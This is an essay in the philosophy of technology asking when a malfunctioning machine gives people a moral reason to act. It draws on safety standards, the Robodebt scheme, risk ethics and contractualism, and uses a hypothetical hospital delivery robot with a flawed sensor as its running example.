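IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that control hazards, such as a valve that shuts off the flow in a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates*, the standard divides failures into dangerous and safe ones. A failure is dangerous if it could put the safety system in a dangerous state or leave it unable to do its job, and safe otherwise. Engineers then divide each group into failures that tests or operators detect and failures that go undetected.

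Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the definitions from the process-industry version of the standard. A dangerous failure impedes or disables the safety action, while a safe failure favours it, so that the device acts unnecessarily. Suppose the shut-off valve malfunctions by closing for no reason, and the plant loses a day's production. Lundteigen says that the consequences of safe failures are mainly economic, but that unexpectedly stopping and restarting a large plant can also create risks.

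The hospital robot's obstacle sensor can fail in two ways. If it misses a visitor, the robot may run into her. If it detects one who isn't there, the robot stops in an empty corridor and delivers the linen late.

Lundteigen also points out that nobody can classify a failure as safe or dangerous without knowing how the device is used. A valve that won't close is a dangerous failure where closing it protects people, but a safe one where opening it protects them. This supports Franssen's third step fairly well. An inspector with the valve on her bench can establish that it is stuck, and therefore malfunctioning, but she can't tell whether it endangers anyone without knowing which pipe it came from.

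Designers can change whether a failure is dangerous. In one of Lundteigen's examples, engineers change a relay, an electrically operated switch, so that it carries current in normal operation and goes to the safe position when the current stops. Loss of power, which used to be a dangerous failure, is now a safe one, though power cuts are as frequent as before.

A common measure of how a device fails is the safe failure fraction. IEC's *safe failure fraction* (2016), an entry in an online database of technical properties, defines it as the share of a device's random hardware failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

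safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

Suppose a sensor has six safe failures, three dangerous failures that its self-test detects, and one dangerous failure that goes undetected in every million hours of operation. Its safe failure fraction is (6 + 3) ÷ (6 + 3 + 1), or 90%.

Detected dangerous failures are counted alongside safe ones because someone who knows about a failure can repair the device quickly or take other precautions, whereas an undetected failure in a device that rarely has to act can remain hidden until the next scheduled test. This reasoning assumes that people respond. If the hospital ignores the warning light, the three detected failures are as bad for visitors as the undetected one, and only six failures in ten are harmless.

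A machine can also malfunction more often without becoming more dangerous. Suppose the maker changes the sensor so that it has twelve safe failures per million hours instead of six, and nothing else changes. The robot now stops for imaginary visitors twice as often and is worse at delivering linen, but real visitors are as safe as before. Its safe failure fraction rises to 15 out of 16, or nearly 94%. Lundteigen reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 added separate categories for failures that don't affect the safety function, so that makers could not count them as safe when certifying a product. If makers could still count them, ten such failures per million hours would raise the original sensor's fraction from 90% to 95%.

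The rate of dangerous failures is what matters to visitors. One undetected failure per million hours is a low rate for a single robot, which would average about 114 years of continuous use between such failures. But a maker with a thousand of these robots in constant use should expect one about every six weeks.

These categories only partly support Franssen. The IEC devised them for protective equipment, where a dangerous failure is a failure to do the job. They show that a malfunction can be harmless even in a device whose purpose is safety, but not that function and safety are separate, which some philosophers deny.

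### Safety as part of the function

Hansson (2002), in *The dual nature of technological concepts*, starts from Stan Godlovitch's definition of when one tool is functionally superior to another. The better tool must produce the intended results at least as well, make them easier or cheaper to achieve, and have no worse unintended results. Hansson drops the cost condition, because people call an overpriced hammer too expensive, not a bad hammer. He keeps the condition about unintended results and extends it to cover both certain and possible harms.

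On the resulting view, a machine's function has a positive side, what it should do when people operate it properly, and a negative side, the absence of unintended effects. A motor that vibrates too much is malfunctioning even if it turns at the right speed. A CD player that tends to explode is still a CD player, but a bad one. Hansson notes that Franssen seems to disagree, since Franssen called a leaking pen bad but not malfunctioning.

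If Hansson is right, the hospital's robot malfunctions as a delivery robot whenever it runs into someone, even if the linen arrives early, so some hazards are malfunctions by definition. This is the most serious objection to separating the two kinds of reason as sharply as Franssen does, and he has since accepted part of it. In *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor*, Franssen (2014) discusses Georg Henrik von Wright's suggestion that an artefact is morally bad if it has detrimental side-effects. He replies that such side-effects are reasons not to use the artefact in that way, and so part of its instrumental value. On his view, an artefact with bad side-effects is a poor instrument that someone should redesign.

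Still, including safety in the function doesn't turn a function-based reason into a moral one. Many unintended effects harm nobody except the user. A vibrating motor may only wear out its own bearings, and a leaking pen stains its owner's fingers. A machine can also malfunction on the positive side alone, as the iron does. So even on Hansson's account, a malfunction doesn't by itself imply that bystanders are in danger.

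The more important problem is that a function-based reason applies only to people who want the machine to perform that function. If the robot's function is to deliver linen without hitting anybody, its collisions give no such reason to a callous hospital that wants only the linen, because the robot does everything the hospital wants. What the hospital owes the visitor is still a reason to stop the robot, whether or not the collision is called a malfunction.

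Hansson's negative criterion also depends on what else is available. He says people would regard a hammer that never hit its user's thumb as better than ordinary hammers. Few people would list "does not leak toxic substances" among the qualities of a good camera until they came across leaking cameras. This is a sensible account of how standards develop. But if every delivery robot on the market hit people equally often, buyers might regard the collisions as normal, and a broken ankle would still be just as bad for the visitor.

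One could save the objection by treating "malfunctioning" as a partly moral word, like "cruel", so that anyone who uses it is committed to a moral criticism. Van de Poel and Kroes (2006), in *Technology and Normativity*, ask how far claims about malfunctioning relate to moral norms and how far to norms of practical rationality. A purely moral answer is hard to accept, because the burnt-out iron is plainly malfunctioning and saying so doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

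Hansson's account is closer to the way people talk, since hardly anyone would say that an exploding CD player was in good working order because it had played music well until then. It also gives the hospital a better answer to a maker who insists that the robot works because it delivers the linen. But it only reclassifies the danger to the visitor as a malfunction.

### Malfunction as evidence

A better reply to Franssen, which does not redefine the word, is that people trust a machine partly because engineers have tested it, and they ran those tests on machines in working order. A robot with a worn arm differs somewhat from the robot that passed, so the hospital has lost some of its grounds for thinking it safe, even though it may not know that the robot has become more dangerous.

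How much it has lost depends on what caused the fault. Engineers call it a common cause failure when several devices fail within a short time for a shared reason. Lundteigen distinguishes the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor, which explains why one cause affected several devices. Identical parts, shared surroundings and shared maintenance staff are coupling factors. In one of her examples, two shut-off valves fail to close because their actuators, the parts that move the valves, are identical and undersized. In the hospital, a contractor who never greased the robot's arm may never have cleaned its sensor either.

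A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose contractors have neglected 100 of 1,000 robots and looked after the other 900. Among the neglected robots, 60% have worn arms and 20% have faulty sensors. Among the others, the figures are 5% and 1%. Suppose also that the two faults are independent within each group. Overall, 29 robots have a faulty sensor, or about 3%. But 105 robots have a worn arm (60 neglected and 45 others), and between 12 and 13 of these also have a faulty sensor. So learning that a robot has a worn arm raises the chance that it has a faulty sensor from about 3% to about 12%, although the arm itself can't hurt anyone.

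The hospital now has a good reason to check the sensor. If a technician finds that the gears came from a bad batch and would have worn out however well the contractor had treated them, the slow arm is no longer evidence of neglect, and the estimate falls back to about 3%.

Even the iron may be dangerous. An owner who doesn't know why it stopped heating can't rule out a loose wire touching the metal casing. Such a fault doesn't matter if he unplugs the iron and uses it as a paperweight, but if he leaves it plugged in where a guest might pick it up, he is risking the guest's safety.

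A defender of Franssen could fairly warn against taking this reply to prove too much. The evidence comes from a departure from tested behaviour, which needn't be a malfunction. Suppose the robot suddenly starts finishing its rounds in half the time. It still delivers the linen, but the hospital should be at least as worried as it is about the slow arm, because the robot may have stopped detecting people and so no longer stops for them. Conversely, an old lift may have juddered at the third floor for years while inspectors certified it annually. The judder is a malfunction, but it no longer gives any new evidence about the lift's safety.

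The reply therefore establishes a rule of thumb but does not refute Franssen's claim about meaning. An unexplained malfunction in a machine that could hurt people is usually a reason to find out more. When a mistake would harm other people, that reason is a moral one, and it weakens as the explanation for the fault becomes clearer.

### Brakes, alarms and dykes

Some artefacts exist to protect people, and a malfunction reduces or removes that protection. Kroes and van de Poel (2014) use sea dykes as an example in *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. A dyke's function is to stop the land behind it from flooding, and they argue that this is hard to distinguish from keeping the people there safe. Engineers design dykes to safety standards, and the law sets safety norms for them. A knife's function, by contrast, doesn't include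 survival, even though cutting bread may help someone survive. Similarly, a hygrometer's function is only to measure humidity, though this can help a museum protect its paintings.

Kroes and van de Poel conclude that dykes embody the value of safety, meaning that people designed them for safety and that, as a result, their designed features can produce it in suitable circumstances. A designer's good intentions are not enough to make an object embody a value. People may cherish pacemakers because designers made them to save lives, but they would have no reason to cherish one so badly designed that it was likely to kill its wearer. They could still admire what the designer was trying to do.

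Franssen's third step looks much less secure for artefacts like these. If a dyke is malfunctioning and people live behind it, it follows almost immediately that they have less protection than a sound dyke would give them. Franssen can correctly answer that he denied only a *general* connection, and that this one depends on what dykes are for. But that answer is of limited help to people in charge of a dyke, a fire alarm or a set of brakes, because the exceptions are what they are responsible for.

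The moral reason in these cases often doesn't favour taking the faulty thing out of use. A leaking dyke still holds back most of the sea, so removing it wouldn't help. A hospital fire alarm that fails half the time is better than none, provided nobody relies on it and the hospital posts a watchman on each floor. Failing brakes are a reason not to drive a car, but they give someone already driving it no reason to avoid braking.

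Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, deny that an artefact can embody a value. They argue that artefacts are neutral tools with instrumental value at most, but they defend only a weak form of neutrality, on which artefacts are never moral agents and never morally responsible for their effects. They reject what they call the Strong Neutrality Thesis, on which artefacts never affect the moral evaluation of an action. In their example, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, intending to set off an atomic bomb. Ten million people die if the bomb is there, but nobody is hurt if the suitcase is empty. Anyone who gives consequences some moral weight should agree that the bomb's presence can affect how we evaluate pressing the button.

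The same reasoning covers defective machines. Sending a robot down a corridor may be harmless if its sensor works but wrong if it doesn't, and we can say this without attributing any value to the robot. The weak thesis is therefore enough to explain why a defect can matter morally.

Embodied value is a poor guide to when people have a moral reason to act. If everyone behind a dyke moved away for good, the dyke would still embody safety on Kroes and van de Poel's account, because it could protect people if any were there. But if it started to leak, nobody would be in danger, and any remaining reason to repair it wouldn't be a duty to protect its former neighbours. Kroes and van de Poel can accept this, because they distinguish the value an artefact embodies from the value it realises in practice, and the dyke would no longer realise safety.

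Making the value depend on designers' intentions also raises a difficulty. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that accounts of this kind make the values in technology hard to know and don't allow them to change. He proposes looking instead at which actions an artefact makes more likely in the circumstances. For example, a village might come to depend on an old railway embankment to keep out the sea, though nobody designed it as a flood defence. If the embankment erodes on the seaward side, the villagers lose their protection, but it may still carry trains perfectly well, so the railway has not malfunctioned.

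### Decisions about people

Other systems make decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or who owes the government money. An agency uses the system, but a mistake usually affects someone outside the agency.

In the second half of the 2010s, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. She seems to have concealed 13,000 dollars, and she may receive a demand for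 money she doesn't owe. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "neither fair nor legal".

The arithmetic in this example is correct and the software did what its designers intended, so the defect was in the design rather than in a worn part. Whether the scheme failed at its function depends on how one describes that function. If it was to identify real overpayments, averaging was a bad method for anyone with irregular earnings. If it was to bring in money, the method looked fairly effective until the government had to repay it. An official who cared only about revenue might have had no function-based reason to stop the scheme while it was collecting. He would have had a moral reason throughout, because people were receiving demands for debts they did not owe.

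Raji and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that debates about AI ethics and regulation too often assume that the systems work. They think many deployed systems do not, because the task was impossible, engineers made mistakes, the system failed in untested conditions, or the seller exaggerated what it could do. Their argument is a useful corrective to the idea that whether a machine works matters only to its buyer, because when a system makes decisions about people, its wrong decisions affect them.

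That is as close as a malfunction comes to giving a moral reason by its nature, and it bears directly on the weak second step of Franssen's argument, since the wrong need not involve physical danger. But the connection has exceptions, because whether a malfunction wrongs people still depends on what they were owed. An error that overpays a claimant by ten dollars doesn't wrong her. If a system for issuing debt notices crashes and sends none, the people who would have received false ones are better off, whereas a crash in a system that pays benefits may leave people unable to buy food.

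Agencies that abandon such systems do not always explain the decision in moral terms. *Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. The grounds included doubts about effectiveness, legal challenges and public criticism. On its face, "it didn't work" is a function-based reason and "we might lose in court" is a prudential one. An agency can sincerely give either reason and also have a moral reason that it doesn't mention. So agencies' stated grounds are evidence of what persuaded them, or of what they were willing to say in public, but only weak evidence of what they owed to the people concerned.

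### Machines built to harm

If a torturer's machine breaks down, he has a function-based reason to look for another, but everyone else has reason to welcome the breakdown. Franssen's favourite example of a bad artefact is the machine in Franz Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony", which cuts an account of a condemned man's offence into his skin. *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor* argues that the machine is evil precisely because it is good at torturing. The moral reason not to use it is strongest when it works, and at that point there is no function-based reason to replace it.

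Franssen thinks the badness of an instrument of torture lies in its design, because its designers set out to create something for inflicting pain and should not have brought it into existence. He adds that if such an instrument were so badly designed that it could not hurt anyone, one could hardly call it a bad artefact. Hansson observes that people in civilised circles don't speak of "a good landmine", though they would readily say that somebody had used a good screw in one.

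It doesn't follow that a torture machine's breakdown gives anyone a moral reason to use it, since strapping a man into a broken one may still terrify him. The breakdown does change the case for repair. A worn gear in the hospital's robot is a reason to call a technician, but a technician whom the torturer calls has a moral reason not to repair the torture machine.

For most weapons, whether a malfunction gives a moral reason to withdraw the weapon from use depends on who is holding it. Franssen regards guns as neither good nor bad artefacts, because people use them widely for both good and bad purposes and their design favours neither. A jammed gun may save a cashier's life if it belongs to a robber, but may lead to the cashier's death if it belongs to a police officer who is trying to stop the robber from shooting.

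A harmful machine does not always become harmless when it fails. At the end of Kafka's "In the Penal Colony", the officer in charge of the execution machine takes the condemned man's place, and the machine breaks down and stabs him to death instead of writing on him. An unexploded submunition in a farmer's field is a more ordinary example. Neither the farmer nor the soldiers who fired it have any use for it, so neither has a function-based reason to do anything about it. The case for clearing the field rests entirely on the danger to the people who will walk there.

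## When a defect's risk wrongs other people, and who must act

Almost every machine poses some risk to other people, so that risk alone doesn't show that a machine should be withdrawn. A hospital that refused to run anything that might hurt a visitor would have no lifts or ambulances, and even a delivery robot that is working properly can break someone's ankle. So if a defect gives the hospital a moral reason to withdraw a robot, the risk the defect adds must differ in some way from the risks the hospital may permissibly impose.

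To compare the proposals, suppose a maker has sold delivery robots to 500 hospitals, and all the robots have a flaw in their detection program that occasionally makes them lose track of whoever is in front of them. The same million people use these hospitals' corridors every year, and the flaw adds one in a million to each person's yearly chance of dying, so it kills one person a year on average. In a given year, there is about a 37% chance that it kills nobody and about a 26% chance that it kills two or more people. Over ten years, the chance that it kills nobody is roughly one in 22,000.

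### Expected harm against benefit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), "risk" in many technical disciplines means the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. This usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. By this measure, the flaw's risk is one death a year. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) describes the dominant rule in risk analysis, which permits imposing a risk if its total benefits outweigh the total expected harm.

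Suppose the health authorities are willing to spend up to ten million dollars elsewhere to prevent one death. By this rule, the maker should fix the defect if that costs less than ten million dollars a year, and may leave it alone if fixing it costs more.

The usual argument for the rule is that it saves the most lives in the long run. In Hansson's example, a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With numbers that large, chance mostly evens out, and making belts compulsory will save about a hundred people a year. The argument is weaker for rare events. A 0.1% chance of killing fifty people has a lower expected harm than a 10% chance of killing one (0.05 deaths against 0.1), but nobody choosing between them can know which will kill fewer people.

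The robots fall between these examples. One year is too short for chance to even out, though a decade is long enough to make some deaths almost certain. A hospital with 2,000 of the million people should expect one death from the flaw every 500 years, so its manager cannot rely on outcomes averaging out. Hansson answers that a decision can belong to a large group of decisions for which somebody has adopted the rule as a policy. A regulator who deals with hundreds of defects a year could adopt such a policy, and the manager could then follow it.

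Hansson's more serious objection is that the rule leaves out who bears the harm. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the repair, or she can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends in the repairman and ten if she releases the gas, so the rule requires her to send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse, because sending him in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

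The rule also allows a benefit to one person to make up for a risk to another. It permits the maker to leave the flaw alone if doing so saves eleven million dollars a year, even if all the savings go to shareholders who never visit these hospitals. The number of expected deaths matters, but it can't be the only consideration.

### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson starts instead from the claim that each person has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm to her health or property. "Prima facie" means that other considerations can override the right, and the task is to say when they do.

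A risk may wrong someone even if it never harms them. Hansson gives the case of an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, so if only actual results counted, she would have acted rightly, and few people would accept that. Smith discusses a similar case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a person subjects someone else to a risk but causes no harm. It could still be legitimate to punish him, perhaps severely. A natural explanation, which Smith calls the Risk Thesis, is that we have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

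Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk, so an absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid anyone to drive in a town where other people live. In Thomson's example, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death.

One response is that the right lapses when the probability is small enough. Hansson reports that the most common proposals treat a risk of death as negligible below one in 100,000 or one in a million. The flaw in the robots seems to fall right at the lower limit. But his discussion concerns risks over a lifetime, and someone who visits these hospitals for fifty years has about a one in 20,000 chance of dying because of the flaw. Such a limit also doesn't take into account how many people are at risk, or how many other defects they face. Robert Nozick raised the deeper objection that a tradition which counts stealing a pin as a violation of rights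 has no principled way to set such a limit. Hansson notes that a slight chance of a large harm may differ morally from a certain slight harm, but he agrees that the theory of rights doesn't itself provide a limit.

Consent does not solve the problem either. If every risk required the actual consent of everyone it affected, any one person could stop everyone else from driving or burning coal. If the hospital posted a notice that anyone who enters accepts the risk from the robots, walking past it would be poor evidence of consent, because a woman whose father is dying upstairs will go in whatever the notice says.

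Hansson allows people to put someone at risk only if the risk belongs to a wider social system that leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the benefits. Requiring each risk to bring her a greater benefit would stop most traffic, since other people's driving is usually of no use to her. He therefore allows exchanges of risk, such as drivers accepting the danger from one another's driving. The exchange can be indirect, as when she lives near a factory whose products she never buys and someone else lives near the factory that supplies her. The share must be fair because a system could benefit everyone and still leave one class with nearly all the dangerous work and very little of the gain.

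The ordinary risk from robots without the flaw can pass this test, because a visitor may be a patient next year and will then want her medicine on time. The added risk from the flaw is harder to justify, since the flaw doesn't deliver anyone's medicine faster. The benefit is the money saved by not correcting it. The visitor gets something in return for her one-in-a-million risk if the hospitals pass those savings on to patients, but nothing if the maker keeps them.

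A defender of the maker could answer that the visitor benefits from the system as a whole, and that no system can afford to remove every flaw. This is correct, so the right doesn't require machines to be perfect. But the argument applies to the system's policy on defects, not to each defect that a company finds it convenient to ignore. The maker would have to show that a policy of leaving flaws like this one alone benefits the visitor and gives her a fair share of the gain, which seems hard to do when a cheap correction is available.

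### What each person could reject

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an action is right if it is justifiable to everyone, meaning that it is permitted by a principle no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a million people with mild headaches can't pool their objections to outweigh one person who would otherwise die.

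Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections to a risk. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends an *ex ante* version, which assesses them before anyone knows who will be hurt and discounts each person's objection by the chance that she will escape harm. An *ex post* version considers the objection of whoever ends up worst off, even if nobody can yet say who that will be.

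Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children will probably die. If a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for that child and the safer one only 8. The same is true for every other child, so *ex ante* contractualism supports the riskier vaccine. *Ex post* contractualism supports the safer one, because death is worse for a child than a paralysed leg.

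The two versions disagree about the flaw in the robots in the same way. A one-in-a-million chance of losing forty years of life shortens a person's life by about 21 minutes on average. Suppose the flaw can be removed only by slowing the robots so much that each of the million people spends five more hours a year waiting for meals and medicines. Most people would probably rather lose the 21 minutes, so *ex ante* contractualism would favour leaving the flaw alone. *Ex post* contractualism compares one person's death with another person's five extra hours of waiting. At least one such death has a 63% chance of happening in the first year and is nearly certain within ten. Rüger thinks the most plausible *ex post* view takes account of these probabilities, but the case for slowing the robots is still strong.

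*Ex ante* contractualism gives a sensible answer here because the people who bear the risk also gain the time. It does much worse if someone else gains. Suppose removing the flaw would not burden the million people at all but would bankrupt the maker's sole owner. Each of them has at most 21 minutes a year at stake, in expectation, while the owner would lose everything he has. If the strongest individual objection decides, the flaw stays, even if the robots run among a billion people and kill a thousand of them a year, because adding people doesn't strengthen anybody's objection. A contractualist could reply that the owner isn't entitled to a fortune that depends on endangering others. That seems right, but the reply relies on a view about entitlement, not on the size of the objections.

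Frick accepts that there is such a problem. In another of his examples, a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones. But if there are 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones means about twenty more deaths among them, and Frick concedes that contractualism then "goes too far" and must be supplemented by other principles, such as concern for the total loss of life. Rüger finds this ad hoc and suspects that contractualism adds little if its defenders can set it aside whenever it gives the wrong answer.

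Rüger's main objection to *ex ante* contractualism concerns ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at one box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave the occupants slightly disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save her, since nobody else's objection is nearly as strong. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of being in a stronger box. If an unharmed life is worth 10 and life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5, letting the villain shoot at the weak box is worth 9.62 to each hostage, and the alternative is worth only 9.52. So *ex ante* contractualism implies sacrificing whoever is in the weak box to spare the others a minor injury. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make such a difference.

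Suppose the program loses track only of people in wheelchairs, and each of a thousand wheelchair users has a one in a thousand chance of dying each year as a result. The expected harm is still one death, so the two cases are the same under the rule about expected harm and benefit. They differ under the right to a fair return, because a thousand people now bear the whole risk of a saving that everyone shares. Under *ex ante* contractualism, each wheelchair user also has a stronger objection, since each loses about 15 days of expected life instead of 21 minutes. But makers often don't know whom a defect endangers. If nobody has checked whom the program misses, then as far as anyone knows each person's risk is one in a million, and the stronger objection seems to disappear.

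Frick's partial answer, as Rüger reports it, is that one can justify a risk to each person in this way only if learning more about her particular case would be a greater burden than anyone can reasonably be expected to bear. A maker who could find the pattern by testing the robot with a wheelchair for an afternoon can't appeal to his ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and proposes discounting objections by the objective risk that people face, not by what anyone knows about it. The wheelchair users could then presumably object from the start. Rüger doubts, however, that objective probabilities of the required sort exist.

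*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualism can't explain why people harmed by risky but socially useful practices should receive compensation. On that view, if the risk to a hospital visitor was fully justified to her when she entered, her later injury doesn't seem to give her a claim to compensation.

For most real defects, these disagreements make little difference. If a new program would fix the defect for a few thousand dollars and slow nobody down, a maker who withholds it wrongs people on any of these views. The views differ when the correction is expensive. Hansson's question then seems the best one for the hospital to ask, because it requires reasons that someone could give to a particular visitor for why she should bear this risk and what she gets for it. The number of people at risk still matters. If ten people each face a one-in-a-million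 yearly risk of death, one death is expected about every 100,000 years, and the money for a recall would almost certainly do more good elsewhere.

### Compared with what?

So far, we have compared a flawed robot with the same robot without the flaw, but the hospital may not have that choice. If it withdraws the robots tonight, something else will have to carry the medicines tomorrow morning, and that may be more dangerous.

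Suppose sound robots would kill one person a year among the million, and the flawed ones kill two. If porters with trolleys did the same work, four people would die, mostly because urgent medicines would arrive late. If nobody delivered anything, thirty would die.

| Alternative to the flawed robots | Deaths a year with the alternative | Effect of switching from the flawed robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sound robots | 1 | 1 fewer death |
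| Porters with trolleys | 4 | 2 more deaths |
| No deliveries | 30 | 28 more deaths |

The flaw is equally bad in every row, since it always adds one death a year to what the robots would otherwise cause. But whether the hospital should withdraw the robots depends on which row describes its situation. If it has sound robots in storage, it should use those instead. If its only alternative is porters, the danger from the flaw is still a reason to withdraw the robots, but the patients' need for medicine outweighs it.

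People who argue about this are often answering different questions. The maker says that his robots are safer than porters, a visitor's widower says that the program was faulty, and both can be right. We need to compare the robot with a sound one to judge whether the maker sold something worse than he should have, but the hospital's decision about what to do tomorrow depends on how the robot compares with the alternatives it can actually use by then.

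The available alternatives also change over time. Suppose the maker can correct the program in three weeks. Keeping the flawed robots until then would cause, on average, about one-seventeenth of a death more than using sound robots. Using porters would cause about three times that excess. So the hospital should keep the robots running and press the maker for the correction. Once the correction arrives, the hospital can no longer defend using the flawed version by pointing out how dangerous trolleys are.

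Somebody could also abuse the comparison. A manager who sold the hospital's sound spare robots last year to improve her budget may now be right that the flawed ones are the safest option left. But she is responsible for the lack of a better one, and a patient or visitor whom the flaw injures can complain about the sale even if running the robots was the right decision at the time.

Switching may also move the risk from one group to another. Robots mostly endanger people in corridors, while late medicines endanger patients. Withdrawing the robots would make a visitor safer and a patient less safe, and would raise the total number of deaths. Under the rule about expected harm, only the increase matters. On Hansson's view, the hospital can't justify the visitor's risk by the total alone, but it can justify it if she is likely to be a patient herself some day. An outside contractor who repairs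 the lifts every week but is treated at another hospital has a stronger complaint. The hospital could easily reduce his risk by keeping the robots off his floor while he works.

### Leaving a machine running

Even if somebody should correct the flaw or withdraw the robots, not everyone may have the same duty to do so. Many philosophers think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it. Pushing someone into a river is worse, other things being equal, than failing to pull him out. If the hospital merely allows harm by leaving a defective robot running, its duty to stop the robot might be no stronger than a passer-by's.

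The robot makes the manager's conduct difficult to classify. On Monday, before anyone suspects a fault, she sets the robot to make deliveries for a week. On Wednesday she learns about the flaw and does nothing. On Thursday the robot runs into a visitor. If doing harm requires some bodily movement at the time, the manager did not harm the visitor, because she made no movement on Thursday that contributed to the collision.

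That would be a strange excuse. Philippa Foot, whose work shaped the modern debate, counted both starting a harmful sequence and keeping one going as doing harm, and contrasted them with letting a sequence run its course. The hospital charges the robot every night, loads its crates and holds the lift for it. By Thursday it has kept the robot in the corridor for a day while fully aware of the flaw. The hospital is more like a driver who keeps her foot on the accelerator than someone watching from the pavement.

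A machine that runs without its owner's help is a harder case. Suppose a farmer leaves a solar-powered mower to work a field for the summer and later learns that it no longer stops for people. He doesn't charge it, load it or give it instructions, so perhaps he only allows any harm that follows. But because he put the mower there, he has a stronger duty to act than a hiker who notices the fault.

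The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow, covers this duty in section 39. Someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm, of a type characteristic of that conduct, must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if the conduct was not wrongful. For example, a driver whose lorry breaks down just past a bend, through no fault of hers, can't leave it there without trying to protect oncoming drivers. Similarly, the farmer did nothing wrong in June by setting out a mower that worked, but from the day he learns about the fault, he must take reasonable care to reduce the risk.

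This seems the right answer in morality too. It holds whether leaving a machine running counts as doing harm or allowing it, because someone who put the machine there has a strong duty either way. The distinction matters much more for people who had no part in creating the risk.

### Users, makers and bystanders

The user can usually act soonest. The hospital can stop a robot this afternoon, or run it only at night, without waiting for a redesign. The hospital also decides which corridors the robot uses, and so whom it endangers. A user who departs from a machine's intended use takes on more of the burden of checking that the new use is safe. Franssen gives the example of a person who sits on a cardboard box. If it collapses, he has only himself to blame, because it was up to him to find out whether a box can serve as a chair. Likewise, if the hospital uses its linen robot to carry oxygen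 cylinders, it must establish that this is safe, and it owes that to the people in the corridor as well as to itself.

Makers also have a duty to have good grounds for what they say about a machine. Franssen says that a maker who hands over a machine for a particular use is committed to the truth of his predictions about how it will behave. Users generally can't check those predictions, because few of them know which physical features make the machine work. Franssen therefore gives the predictions the force of a promise and concludes that the maker's beliefs about the machine morally ought to be rationally justified. So a maker who hasn't properly tested his robot but says it stops for people has wronged the hospital, even if the claim turns out to be true.

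But the maker made his promise to the hospital that bought the robot, not to its visitors. The hospital could release him from that promise, for instance by accepting a cheaper robot with a worse sensor, but it can't release him from what he owes a visitor. His duty to visitors must therefore have another source, and the obvious one is that he helped to create the risk. Franssen assigns this responsibility to users and designers together, over and above keeping promises. Since visitors never read the manual, a warning in it helps the maker to meet this responsibility only if the hospital acts on it.

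The maker is also better placed than any user to discover a design flaw. A single hospital would see a death from the robots' flaw once in 500 years and would take it for a freak accident, but the maker can collect reports from all 500 hospitals. Even then the flaw may be hard to detect. Hansson compares three chemicals, each of which causes disease in five out of a thousand people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. This increase is visible in the statistics, but nobody can tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, an increase that can't be distinguished from random variation.

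People can usually tell when a robot has hit somebody, but not whether the flaw was to blame. If sound robots kill one person a year on average, they will kill two or more in about one year out of four by chance. Two deaths in a year would therefore be weak evidence of a flaw, and a maker who only counts deaths could miss it for a long time. The maker has to examine the individual accidents, and preferably the near misses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how engineers did this for air bags. Before carmakers introduced them on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in different crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The air bags still injured many people, mostly slightly, and engineers greatly reduced these injuries by analysing real accidents.

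The maker and the hospital share responsibility, but sharing it doesn't reduce what either must do. If the maker delays, the hospital still has to keep the robots away from people as far as it reasonably can. The maker has to correct the program and say plainly what is wrong, even if the hospital goes on using the robots. Neither is excused because the other could have prevented the accident.

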